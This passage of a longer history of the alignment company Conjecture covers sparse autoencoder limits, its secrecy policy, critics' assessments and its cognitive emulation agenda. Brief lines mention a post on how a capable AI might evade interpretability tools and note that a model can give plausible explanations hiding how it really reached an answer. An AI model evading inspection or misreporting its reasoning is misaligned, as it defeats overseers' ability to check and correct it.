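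A larger dictionary has its own problems. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examines feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into narrower ones, and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The L1 penalty can prevent an autoencoder from recovering the true features even when they are sparse and correspond to directions, although the paper starts from the usual expectation that these two conditions are enough.

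Suppose a model has perpendicular features for "animal" and "lion", and both have a strength of 1 in a text about a lion. Two separate items need codes that add up to 2, but a single item pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a code of about 1.41, so the penalty favours the combined item. The item for "animal" may then respond to every animal except lions, and someone who read only the examples that activate it most would not notice the gap.

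Board games offer a harder test because researchers know what information the network needs. In March 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT* reported that autoencoders applied to a model trained on the game Othello missed 95% of the features the author was looking for. The missing information may still have been in the activations in another form, but a safety check based on the dictionary would have overlooked it.

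The opposite error is to find features that the network never learned. A reader of the 2022 post had suggested trying the method on data that clearly contained few features, to see whether it would find many anyway, and the researchers were curious about the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* addresses a similar concern using models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. If an autoencoder can produce interpretable features from these models, interpretability alone is poor evidence that a feature reflects something a trained model has learned. Some of the structure may come from the input text.

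Researchers have responded with other activation functions, training goals and designs that cover several layers at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a long review of the field's many unsolved problems. Its authors include Biderman of EleutherAI and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Sharkey had already listed several weaknesses of sparse autoencoders in his review of the 2022 post. He expected the method to remain central for the foreseeable future, but thought its features were probably too narrow and not the ones that mattered most to the network. The penalty made codes too small, as with the 0.9 in the example above, and the method did not handle attention heads well. A dictionary also doesn't show how its features interact. He and his collaborators were working on each of these problems.

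## Which of EleutherAI's habits did Conjecture keep, and which did it drop?

Leahy and Black helped found both EleutherAI and Conjecture, but they deliberately made Conjecture less open. When EleutherAI published its first language models in March 2021, it also released the code and an online notebook for running them. Conjecture described its sparse autoencoder publicly but did not release the code, so other researchers had to write their own before they could check the result.

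Conjecture seems to have kept some of EleutherAI's other habits. A shared habit is good evidence that Conjecture inherited it from EleutherAI only if EleutherAI already had it before 2022 and comparable groups, such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, mostly did not. Few of the shared habits meet both conditions.

### Training language models

EleutherAI had trained several language models by mid-2021, and Conjecture planned from the start to train its own. In the session adamShimi hosted, Leahy contrasted this with Redwood, which he believed used only other people's public models. But Anthropic also trained its own models, so the habit was not unique to people from EleutherAI.

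It also had little effect on the interpretability research that Conjecture published. The polytope and weight-matrix projects used Google's InceptionV1 and OpenAI's GPT-2. The sparse autoencoder project used a language model Conjecture had trained, but it was only about a quarter of the size of the smallest GPT-2. None of these models was near the state of the art, although Leahy had wanted to train models in-house partly to study state-of-the-art ones.

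### Sharing code and unfinished work

EleutherAI usually released code with its models. GPT-J, for example, came with its training code, a notebook and a web page where anyone could try it. Conjecture did so only sometimes. Millidge and Black published a notebook with their post on weight matrices, but the company did not release the code for its polytope or autoencoder work. Sharing code was also common elsewhere. Millidge and Black could test an earlier method for translating weights into tokens because the academics who developed it had released their code.

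EleutherAI also published informally early on. Its first-year retrospective mentions *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling*, an Alignment Forum post that collected members' ideas up to that point. But the forum existed for this kind of writing, and many of its users had no connection with EleutherAI, so the habit was not unique to EleutherAI.

Jason Phang, a volunteer at EleutherAI, wrote in 2021 that ideas there turned into full experiments astonishingly quickly, and that the server had a channel called "speedrun". At first, Conjecture's researchers instead spent months polishing a few large pieces of work. In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture explained that it had overestimated how much polish would help with fundraising and had not wanted to embarrass itself.

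The company then switched to short research cycles and promised to publish imperfect and "sometimes even stupid" work more often. It thought the interpretability team had learned more in two months of working this way than in the previous six. When a reader of the post on weight matrices asked for shorter, lower-effort posts, Millidge and Black said they planned to write some.

Conjecture said it was publishing faster because it wanted more outside criticism and because other interpretability researchers had convinced it that many useful small experiments were never published. It did not mention EleutherAI, although two of its founders had spent nearly two years there and the group already worked quickly and informally. The company seems to have dropped this habit and then relearned it from experience.

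### Author lists, rival theories and hiring

Long author lists are weak evidence of a habit carried over from EleutherAI. The polytope paper had 11 authors, including all three founders, and the papers on the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B had 12 and 17. But the post on weight matrices had only two authors, and the one on sparse autoencoders had three. Long author lists also appeared outside EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues cite an Anthropic paper from April 2022 with 31 authors.

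Conjecture's researchers were also willing to pursue conflicting ideas. Black co-wrote a paper arguing that directions could not fully explain a network, then a post that assumed they could. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on many subjects, including protein folding and computer-generated art, but working on many subjects is different from testing rival explanations of the same thing. A likelier influence than EleutherAI is Shimi, who had come from independent research and believed that alignment needed many different approaches.

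Conjecture's hiring was closer to EleutherAI's practice. Horace He, another volunteer, wrote in 2021 that EleutherAI was full of people without traditional credentials. Conjecture accepted Alignment Forum posts as job applications, which gave people without degrees or academic papers a way to apply, though it also wanted engineers with supercomputing experience. Redwood hired mostly people who had not done machine-learning research before, so this openness was not unusual among new alignment organisations.

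Candour about failure is the habit Conjecture most plausibly inherited from EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues say that the Discord server's light-hearted tone made people comfortable sharing half-tested guesses and negative results, which they consider rare in more traditional research. Conjecture was similarly open about its partly failed prediction on polytopes, its inconclusive autoencoder results and janus's mistake about mode collapse. But Shimi, who gave the harshest assessment of a single project when he reviewed Refine, has no documented connection with EleutherAI.

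The staff list complicates the whole comparison, because Black is the only leader of the interpretability work whose time at EleutherAI is on record. Sharkey, Millidge and Braun may have learned their habits elsewhere, and EleutherAI had not yet published its own interpretability research in October 2022. Conjecture took text for its experiments from the Pile, but many other groups were also using it by then.

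### From volunteers to employees

Conjecture gave reasons for some of the changes. In its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the company wrote that alignment research needed coordinated organisations that could use their resources in a trustworthy way. It called this a major reason for founding Conjecture "rather than just supplying EleutherAI with more compute".

| Practice | EleutherAI | Conjecture |
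|---|---|---|
| Labour | Unpaid volunteers | Employees, with pay meant to compete with the largest technology companies |
| Location | Online | London preferred, with exceptions |
| Discussion | Mostly in public text channels | Internal, with sensitive matters kept out of writing where possible |
| Trained models | Weights available to everyone | Weights private unless the company decided otherwise |

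By paying people, Conjecture addressed EleutherAI's difficulty in relying on volunteers. Nat Friedman, whom Phang and colleagues thank for helping EleutherAI, later invested in Conjecture.

Conjecture only partly gave up remote work. Leahy told Perez that in-person work let researchers debate proposals at any time and let engineers program in pairs or talk through a problem when stuck. But some employees spent a few months of the year with their families abroad, and others could not move to London. The company preferred applicants who could work in person but encouraged others to apply.

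### Why did Conjecture keep its work private by default?

In its April 2022 announcement, Conjecture described its publishing model as "non-disclosure-by-default". Staff would review all work for infohazards (true information whose spread could cause harm) before sharing it. Several readers immediately noticed that this seemed the opposite of EleutherAI's approach.

Leahy's main argument was that nobody can take information back once it has spread. A group that waits can think first and still publish later, instead of sharing everything immediately and having to limit the damage afterwards. He said the aim was to make publishing a deliberate choice, not to make it as difficult as possible.

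Leahy also thought Conjecture would need such a rule. Lack of alignment was arguably one thing limiting how useful language models were, so progress on alignment might also make them more powerful. He considered it almost certain that serious work on current systems would produce ideas of this kind. EleutherAI had already had trouble with them. He thought its volunteers had done astonishingly well at not publicising every discovery, but that an open server limited what they could keep private.

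Leahy denied that this was a complete reversal, saying that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything and had always weighed the benefits and risks of publishing. He was right about finished models, since EleutherAI's members had already ruled out releasing one of unprecedented size.

His description leaves out that the volunteers' day-to-day work on the server followed what Phang and colleagues call a "public-by-default" convention. EleutherAI reviewed products after its members had discussed them in public, while Conjecture wanted to review ideas before they left the company. For most research this reversed the default, though Leahy called it "a bit of a change".

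In April 2022, Leahy repeated EleutherAI's earlier argument that large language models were dangerous mainly because people knew that they were possible and that larger ones worked better. Someone who believes this can consistently publish the weights of a model whose design is already well known while keeping a new idea private.

### What did the infohazard policy cover?

Conjecture published its internal policy on 29 July 2022. The company wanted outsiders to hold it to its rules, other organisations to adopt similar ones, and readers to suggest improvements. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Gao, among others, had commented on drafts.

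The policy applied to employees, interns and outside collaborators, and only to information that could speed up the development of AGI. It did not cover anything that was merely embarrassing or bad for the company's reputation. Conjecture gave five examples of information that staff should presume to be dangerous:

1. Code that trains networks faster.
2. A new technique that does so.
3. A specific new theory that leads to such a technique.
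4. The fact that Conjecture had used a published technique to train networks faster.
5. The fact that Conjecture was interested in using one.

The last two items are surprising because the technique would already be public. Conjecture worried that its interest would draw other people's attention to the technique. This extends the old argument about GPT-3, since if knowing that something works is the dangerous part, then even endorsing it can do harm.

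Secrecy also applied inside the company. Conjecture supported this with a short calculation. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, and people act independently, the chance that 30 people all do so is

P = p³⁰

This gives 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and only 4% at 90%. Conjecture concluded that anything it told the whole company would eventually leak. It therefore divided information into three levels:

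| Level | Who may know | What it takes to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree to make it public |
| Public | Everyone | Nothing, and the company treats the decision as permanent |

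Conjecture usually applied the levels to whole projects or code repositories, because individual ideas were too hard to track. It accepted that this would hide some harmless material. It also asked staff to avoid the private level where they could, because it is often unclear who belongs to a group.

Conjecture's "non-disclosure-by-default" policy made secrecy the default only for projects that might conceivably lead to progress in AI capabilities. The project lead and the coordinator chose a level of secrecy for each new project. They could make a project public from the start, with no later vote needed, though Conjecture still asked staff to use discretion about public projects.

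The policy's examples of public outlets included LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the public channels of EleutherAI's Discord server, which Leahy and Black still helped to run. Under the new rules, mentioning a Conjecture project in one of those channels counted as publishing it.

Conjecture differed most from EleutherAI in how it handled written records. EleutherAI's server kept a searchable record of nearly everything, but Conjecture told employees to share secret and private information in conversation rather than in messages or documents when possible. Conjecture acknowledged that writing makes cooperation easier but worried about the traces it leaves. For example, it warned staff that a shared online document's editing history can reveal deleted passages.

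### Who decided, and what exceptions were there?

Leahy was the infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line, in that order. Anyone could ask to begin a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

Each secret or private project had a document listing who could know about it. To add someone to a secret project, a member spoke to the project lead and then gave the other members a chance to object. If anyone did, Leahy decided. He could also veto someone everyone else had accepted, though he was supposed to do so only if he had private information about the risk.

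Members could also exempt particular facts from a project's secrecy, a practice Conjecture called whitelisting. For example, a team secretly testing a faster training method might need engineers to repair its computers. The team could agree in writing that the engineers may know which machines it uses but not what it runs on them. The exempted facts would then follow the rules for private information. Leahy also had to respect these limits.

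Publishing private work also required outside approval. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth as reviewers, but had not confirmed any of them when the policy came out. In April, the company had promised only to seek feedback from outside researchers.

Conjecture asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anyone who intentionally leaked information, including senior managers, would lose their job, while people who made honest mistakes would normally keep theirs. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional and explain his decision to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would lead the inquiry, and the company might also bring in outside reviewers.

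Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* includes examples of difficult cases. In one, an employee on a secret project meets someone at an informal gathering who has a closely related idea, and they may never get another chance to talk. The employee can listen but must not discuss the project. In another, an employee thinks an experiment has a small chance of improving AI capabilities. The employee may discuss the idea freely if that chance is very low and the idea would help alignment.

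Staff were supposed to be honest about the policy if someone asked, and to explain that they followed rules that hid some of their work. Otherwise, the company advised them to avoid implying that infohazards existed and to talk about other projects. Together, these instructions made it hard for an outsider to notice how much Conjecture was leaving out.

Conjecture expected secrecy to be stressful. Many employees were young immigrants whose colleagues were also their main friends, and friends at a research company tend to talk about research. The company considered giving people a mixture of secret and public projects, or letting a trusted friend know roughly what a project was about. It promised neither, and wrote that it should generally avoid employing people who found secrets difficult to keep. It also wanted refusing to answer to be socially acceptable, so that nobody would have to apologise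 for it.

### Was the procedure practical?

Readers had several objections to the procedure. One, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought requiring unanimous agreement was a poor way to run a group that needed to move quickly. This reader suggested letting one person decide, unless a certain number of others blocked the decision.

Another reader noticed that a secret became harder to relax as more people learned it. For example, if each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to make a secret private, the members of a team of three will all agree 73% of the time, but those of a team of ten only 35%. This is odd, because a secret known to ten people is already less secure than one known to three. The reader wanted a rule that depended less on the size of the group.

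The Lightcone reader also expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested asking them to commit to answering within a month. Leahy could cause delays too, since researchers would need him whenever they wanted to consult someone new. The reader proposed that he answer simple questions the same day and decide within two days whether a collaborator could join.

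Another complaint was that the policy explained how to handle dangerous information but not how to recognise it. It gave five examples and otherwise left project leads and the coordinator to use their own judgement. All the examples were about training networks faster, but a company that studied language models might also discover other ways to make them more capable. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after trying the policy for a few months.

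### Too much knowledge in one place

Leahy might have been the only person who knew about all of the company's projects. The Lightcone reader worried that it is hard to make good strategic decisions without anyone to discuss the whole situation with, and recommended giving a second person full access.

Critics of Conjecture later argued that employees who do not know what most projects involve, or even how many there are, cannot judge whether the company is making AI more dangerous or warn the chief executive about a bad plan. They compared the secrecy policy to the way hedge funds and classified research programmes divide up information, and called it one of the strictest at any AI company. They were unsure how much harm it did in practice because they did not know how much Conjecture was keeping secret internally.

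They also doubted that the policy would last. Leahy had changed his mind about releasing language models more than once since 2019, and he or the company's owners could abandon an internal rule if it became commercially inconvenient. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the policy as a safeguard, but a weaker criticism of Leahy's judgement, because the risk of releasing a model depends on what other developers have already released.

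In its reply to these critics, Conjecture said it had answered detailed questions from potential funders in 2022 and was willing to publish those conversations if the other participants agreed. It also said it had organised public debates about research and wanted AI companies to be more open about their safety plans. This was some evidence of openness about strategy, but Conjecture did not discuss the infohazard policy or address the concern that employees and outsiders could not examine secret projects.

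### Can anyone check or build on secret research?

The more basic objection is that outsiders cannot check secret work. A research group may sincerely but wrongly believe it has a dangerous insight, or may claim to have one because it has nothing else to report, and funders may be unable to tell the difference. Yet publishing every such idea to prove it exists could spread the dangerous ones, which the group wants to avoid.

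Withholding information caused problems for Conjecture on the first weekend, when Leahy didn't share his reasons for thinking that its interpretability tools would work on more advanced systems. In 2023, critics complained that Conjecture had withheld details of its new research plan.

Outside review of private work would have helped, since a reviewer such as Christiano could have told others whether an argument was sound without repeating it. But under the policy, the company consulted reviewers only about publication, so they would not have seen work it never tried to publish.

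The other drawback is that researchers cannot build on one another's results. Perez had raised this problem in April, and Conjecture did not dispute it. It wrote in its policy that most ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, that brain food is valuable only if people share it, and that asking many colleagues about one's work helps a lot.

Conjecture thought common rules for sharing private information could make organisations more willing to talk. If Conjecture and Redwood both knew who could hear a piece of private information, they could discuss it without working out new terms each time. For the time being, the main penalty for a leak between organisations would be a ruined reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough in a small field.

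The plan depended on other groups joining in. Conjecture reported in November that many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, though it knew of one that had done so privately. But other alignment groups had been more willing to cooperate than the company had expected. They had given feedback and invited its staff to workshops, so useful exchanges were possible without a shared policy.

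### What did Conjecture publish, and what did it withhold?

Conjecture published a great deal for a company with a reputation for secrecy. By the end of 2022, it had released work on simulators, mode collapse, polytopes, weight matrices, normalisation and sparse autoencoders. It also published essays on method, summaries of other people's views and an account of its mistakes.

This fits the written policy better than the slogan in the April announcement. Under the policy, research that aimed to explain existing models could start as public, but projects that might improve them were supposed to stay secret. When Conjecture promised in November to publish faster, it said it would continue to isolate infohazardous work.

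Conjecture later followed up publicly on its readers' suggestion that better initial weights might help new models learn faster. A method that worked would have been a new technique for training networks faster, which was the second example of dangerous information on the policy's list. Secrecy was less useful because the readers had already raised the idea in public, but the case shows how hard it is to separate research that explains training from research that improves it.

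Readers cannot tell from the published work how much Conjecture withheld. The policy discouraged staff from learning even how many secret projects there were unless they needed to know. Unreleased code is not a reliable sign of secret results, because there can be ordinary engineering reasons for not sharing it. Conjecture said the polytope code, for example, relied on internal systems.

It is also unclear what happened to the models Conjecture trained, including the best-documented one, the small transformer from the autoencoder project. Leahy said in April that the company might release some of its models after consulting outside researchers. The November retrospective describes a system for running large language models but names no model that the company had trained or released.

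Conjecture's researchers used EleutherAI's Pythia models to study how language models change during training. Conjecture had stopped releasing weights by default, but its research still benefited from EleutherAI's decision to keep releasing them.

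## What did critics say, and why did the company change its agenda?

Conjecture's founders were among the first to say publicly that its early research had fallen short. In its retrospective of 23 November 2022, Conjecture (2022) wrote that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". In February 2023 it announced a new agenda, cognitive emulation. That June, anonymous critics published a long assessment of the company and its chief executive.

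### The founders' own verdict

The founders judged their work by whether it made alignment more likely to be solved in time. They expected AGI soon and thought alignment research had to advance much faster than ordinary science, so doing as well as other young groups would not have reassured them.

In interpretability, they looked for new "affordances", meaning things a discovery lets researchers do that they couldn't do before. The polytope lens had provided none, and they called its current practical use "negligible". They also complained that a post on how a capable AI might evade future interpretability tools offered no technical answer, though it treated the problem more thoroughly than earlier writing had.

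The simulators essay was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about GPT did not find it helpful. The founders regretted spending months on one essay when they could have run short projects on questions alignment researchers disagreed about. Shimi's work on method had clarified the company's strategy but mostly described why alignment was hard, and Refine had missed its goal.

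The founders were most pleased with Conjecture's work outside research. The company had become stable enough to act as fiscal sponsor for two training programmes in London, ARENA and a group from SERI MATS, providing their legal and financial administration. The founders called this a "bright spot" but added that training newcomers did not solve the problem either.

They had also changed their minds about coordination. In March 2022 they doubted that anyone could get AI researchers and companies to act together. By November they had found that many people in machine learning had never heard a strong technical argument for worrying about alignment, and they hoped that repeated conversations and public debates would persuade some of them. Leahy soon went much further. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that November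 he attended the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.

The founders planned to replace their separate projects with one agenda that combined mechanistic interpretability, the study of language models, Shimi's work on method, and building research tools. They still believed the field needed many different approaches, but they lacked the resources to pursue several themselves. They were nevertheless hiring for more than nine roles, including a security lead and several research engineers.

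Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted the retrospective on the Alignment Forum. One reader, Ben Pace, appreciated that they separated work they liked from progress on alignment. He had found janus's posts and the infohazard policy thoughtful, though he disagreed with parts of them. Another reader agreed that Conjecture had not yet touched the hard core of the alignment problem but thought some of its mistakes were easy to fix.

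The retrospective came slightly too early to cover the interpretability team's most influential work, the sparse autoencoder post, which followed in December. Conjecture said the team was still writing up several results from its new, faster projects, so the retrospective's harshest judgements apply mainly to the slow projects of the first six months.

### Was the research good enough?

The critics of June 2023 were less forgiving. They sent Conjecture a draft, and its senior managers replied with a letter calling it a "hit piece" and offered to respond in detail only if the critics rewrote it, preferably as questions about the company's actual views. The critics published the letter in full, softened their tone and removed two details that came from private exchanges, but kept their main conclusions.

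The critics thought that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a full conference paper. They described much of it as isolated observations that nobody had tested in other settings, with unclear assumptions and evidence that looked cherry-picked. They preferred two projects by Redwood Research. One traced how GPT2-small picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people, such as Jerry and Mary. The other, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activations that should not matter if the explanation is right.

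The critics thought the simulators essay had helped people, especially newcomers. They objected that janus gave no rigorous argument or experiment to support its more speculative claims, such as the idea that a sufficiently large model playing a superintelligent AI would actually be superintelligent. They recommended that Conjecture state how confident it was in each claim and have colleagues review work before publishing it.

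Conjecture's managers agreed that the research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so. They blamed spending too long polishing posts, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand or evaluate. Both complaints can be true, as with the polytope paper, which went through months of feedback and revision but still did not report what share of its clusters had a single meaning.

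One commenter, who had talked to current and former employees, thought the critics were applying the wrong standard. Conjecture had labelled most of its posts as preliminary, and after the polytope paper its researchers had started a new short project roughly every two weeks, looking for a direction worth pursuing. A group that works this way expects most projects to produce little. The commenter added that the posts on singular vectors and sparse coding, each produced by about three people in a couple of weeks, had led several independent researchers to change what they worked on.

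A second commenter replied that anyone could claim to be looking for a rare success, so funders needed some positive reason to expect one. The critics agreed and said that $10 million and about twenty staff were a lot to commit to speculation. They compared Conjecture unfavourably with the Alignment Research Center's three-person theory team, which included Paul Christiano, who already had a strong research record. The first commenter answered that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on its public research, so its team was two to four times as large as the Center's rather than ten.

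Later work supported the first commenter on at least one project, the sparse autoencoder. Three months after the critique, researchers published versions that worked on language models. The critics could fairly answer that a promising lead is not a finished result, but anyone applying their standard would have missed the project's value.

### Did the company grow too fast?

By the time of the critique, Conjecture had at least 22 employees, most of whom had joined in 2022. The critics compared it to a start-up that hires before it has a product anyone wants. A large team takes more time to manage, and people become attached to their projects, which makes it harder to abandon a mistaken direction. They thought growing early was especially risky in alignment, where it can take years to learn whether an idea works. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had a research direction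 that other people in the field found exciting.

The critics also thought the leaders lacked experience. Leahy and Black had learned to manage research mostly at EleutherAI, and Alfour had never run a research laboratory.

The first commenter thought outsiders knew too little to say whom a company should hire. In its letter, Conjecture did not discuss the pace of hiring, but complained more generally that the critics were attacking outdated strategies. The company's history gives the critics some support, because Conjecture replaced its agenda within a year of announcing it and then lost much of the team hired for the old one. Growth had also slowed by June 2023, which the critics attributed to a shortage of money.

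### The chief executive's record

The critics' most personal complaints were about Leahy. The first concerned his announcement in 2019, when he was an undergraduate, that he had replicated GPT-2. His largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, turned out to be weaker than the smallest GPT-2. Leahy later explained publicly that his evaluation code was faulty, that he had mixed training data with test data, and that he had tested the model only halfway through training.

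In July 2019, while OpenAI was withholding its largest GPT-2 model over fears of misuse, Leahy released his training code and two smaller models. He intended to release his largest model too, but others talked him out of it. He eventually released it on 13 November, a week after OpenAI released its own. The critics thought publishing the code had been hasty, since someone with enough computing power could have used it to train a better model. They credited him with listening to objections but doubted that he had become more careful since.

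They also held him partly responsible for Stability AI, which raised $100 million and marketed itself as an AGI laboratory. Stability AI recruited from EleutherAI's server and credited the collective with supporting the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. CoreWeave, which had supplied the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B, sold a text service that used EleutherAI's models. The critics thought EleutherAI had mostly failed as a safety project and had instead accelerated AI development. They acknowledged that its models had enabled valuable safety research, and they thought Conjecture itself had contributed far less to the AI race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

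Conjecture replied that the critics were presenting mistakes Leahy had openly admitted as signs of low integrity. On the race, its managers argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone worried about acceleration should oppose those companies and push for a ban. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a collection of paraphrased remarks from his interviews and writing, Leahy likewise rejects the idea that competition relieves individual AI developers of responsibility, because they can choose to stop. Conjecture's reply addresses the larger companies' responsibility but not EleutherAI's.

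The critics' most serious accusation was that Leahy tended to tell each audience what it wanted to hear. One researcher reportedly remembered him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. The critics had also heard complaints that Conjecture exaggerated its standing among safety researchers when it spoke to policymakers. These claims are the hardest to assess because the critics' sources had asked for confidentiality, and neither Conjecture nor readers could check what they said.

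The first commenter had heard the opposite from people who worked at Conjecture, who said Leahy told investors directly that he wanted to reduce the risk of extinction. The critics then clarified that they were accusing him of giving some investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding this goal. Leahy had discussed both the products and the alignment mission publicly in April 2022, which makes outright deception less likely. The accounts of what he emphasised in private meetings still conflict, and both sides rely on unnamed sources.

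### Profit and control

The critics doubted that a company could serve investors and safety equally well. They pointed to Verbalize, a transcription service that Conjecture released in early 2023. They estimated that a third of the staff worked on products, and thought Verbalize was no more powerful than Whisper, a free model, though they knew of no detailed comparison. If a product succeeded, they argued, competitors could copy it and build a better version on a stronger language model. Conjecture would then have to train a stronger model itself or pay a leading AI company to use its model, and either choice would add to the AI race.

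To reduce this pressure, they suggested "springing governance". The founders would keep their financial stake, but their votes would pass to an independent board if a chosen event occurred, such as the company exceeding a certain value or AGI seeming imminent. This would have addressed the weakness Ofer had identified the year before, when Leahy could offer only his own promise to stay in control.

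Conjecture's letter did not respond to the proposal or mention Verbalize. The first commenter defended the investors, saying the ones he knew of seemed to care about safety by venture capitalists' standards. The critics replied that Nat Friedman had publicly expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source release, which fitted badly with Conjecture's infohazard policy.

The critics advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to give nothing more until Conjecture had improved its governance. The first commenter initially thought such advice needed exceptionally strong evidence. After a discussion with the second, he concluded that advising against an employer should require no more evidence than recommending one, though he would still have worded the advice differently. On 16 June, the critics revised their advice to say that Conjecture could be the best choice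 for a small number of people who believed in its new agenda, needed little supervision and could resist any pressure to work on capabilities.

### What is cognitive emulation?

Leahy and Alfour announced the new agenda in a post titled *Cognitive Emulation*, which they called "a naive AI safety proposal". They wanted to build systems that reason in recognisably human ways and have limits their makers can predict. A person should be able to follow how such a system reaches a good answer, whereas an ordinary neural network may reach the same answer by a process no human would use.

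Interpretability researchers usually try to discover how a network does a task after developers have trained it. If their tools fail, people can still use the network. Cognitive emulation instead makes an understandable process a condition of building the system.

Suppose a hospital wants software that recommends treatments. It could train one large network on patients' records and reward the network for good outcomes. An interpretability team might later find directions in the network that represent certain diseases, but could not be sure it had found everything that affects the recommendations. Under the other approach, the software would list the possible diagnoses, look up the evidence for each treatment, rule out dangerous combinations of drugs and weigh the remaining options. A doctor could check every step, and the software should have no abilities beyond those the steps provide.

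The critics thought this resembled process-based supervision, in which people train a system by approving its steps instead of rewarding its results. Both ideas are attractive mainly because they give a system less opportunity to succeed by a method nobody intended. Conjecture's version also aims to limit what the system can do.

It is difficult to make sure that the visible steps are the real ones. A language model that carries out each step of the hospital's procedure may still have abilities that nobody asked for, and it can write a plausible human explanation for an answer it reached differently. Yudkowsky's example of factoring 8,633 shows that predicting human text does not require thinking as the writer did. Someone would have to confirm that the model's internal computation matched its stated reasoning, which is an interpretability problem. The new agenda could reduce this problem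 by dividing the work into simpler parts, but it could not eliminate it.

Human thought may also be hard to divide up. Another post by Alfour and a colleague, which LessWrong lists among the company's work, is titled *Human decision processes are not well factored*, meaning that they don't separate cleanly into independent parts. A faithful emulation would have to copy this, because a design with cleaner divisions would be easier to inspect but less like a person.

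Conjecture released few technical details because of its infohazard policy. Two LessWrong users asked for more in *Questions about Conjecture's CoEm proposal*. One of them, NicholasKees, had co-written a post with janus that LessWrong also lists under Conjecture. Readers asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind it, and the critics said in June that Conjecture had not answered.

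Conjecture's managers complained that the critics had ignored the company's current direction, and the critics replied that there was little public information to discuss. The critics considered the project extremely ambitious and suggested showing the details privately to a few trusted researchers. That would have kept any dangerous ideas private while letting someone outside the company judge whether the plan made sense.

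### Why did Conjecture change direction?

Conjecture gave some of its reasons in the retrospective, before it announced the new agenda. It wrote that limited funding required it to choose one line of research, and that its early projects had moved too slowly given that AGI might arrive soon. The polytope work had also given researchers no new way to inspect or control a model.

The retrospective criticises the founders' own results rather than interpretability as a whole, so it does not show that they had lost faith in the field that winter. The plan of November 2022 still included interpretability, and Conjecture's researchers were publishing interpretability results as late as 21 February 2023.

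The sparse autoencoder post suggested that it might be better to build models without superposition, which hints at how the founders may have moved from one agenda to the other. Cognitive emulation applies similar reasoning to the whole system, on the grounds that it is better to build something understandable than to struggle with something that isn't. No published statement shows that the post influenced their decision.

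Another reason was a worry that the large AI companies would adopt only safety measures that required little effort, according to a former intern who summarised Conjecture's strategy in the summer of 2023 and later published the summary with comments from staff. If those measures were not enough, someone had to develop and defend a more demanding alternative. Interpreting a finished model takes little effort from its developer, while cognitive emulation would require the developer to build a different kind of system.

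The critics put more weight on money. They understood that Conjecture had tried to raise a second large round from investors close to effective altruism, had mostly failed, and had then concentrated on venture capital and products. The retrospective supports part of this, since it expresses regret about not starting on products and venture capital sooner. But a shortage of money better explains why Conjecture settled on a single agenda than why it chose cognitive emulation, which was at least as ambitious as interpretability and had no obvious product in 2023.

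Staff departures probably did not cause the change, because most came after it. The two researchers behind janus left in late 2022, before the announcement. According to the critics, many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change, which means they left in the first half of 2023. Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Braun joined him there. Black, the other lead author of the polytope paper, remained a director until December 2023.

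### From a new agenda to the end of the project

Conjecture was little larger when Leahy marked its second anniversary in *2 Years* (2024) than it had been at the time of the critique. Endole's figures imply that its assets fell by just over half during 2024, so losing the same amount again would have used up the rest.

In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software. The company changed course again in 2025. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* attributes this to funding constraints and commercial competition, citing a retrospective that Leahy wrote in 2026. This secondhand paraphrase is weak evidence of his exact reasoning, but it agrees with the company's accounts, which show it was running short of money.

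In March 2026, Leahy announced in that retrospective that the Conjecture project was ending. He was leaving to become US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. This explains why recent biographies describe his leadership of Conjecture in the past tense. Conjecture Ltd may still exist on paper, since ending a project does not by itself dissolve a company, and Endole still listed him as the only director earlier that year.

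The critics had feared that commercial pressure would push Conjecture into training ever larger models. Nothing in the public record suggests that it did. Conjecture ran into another problem they had raised, that larger companies could offer similar products based on better models.
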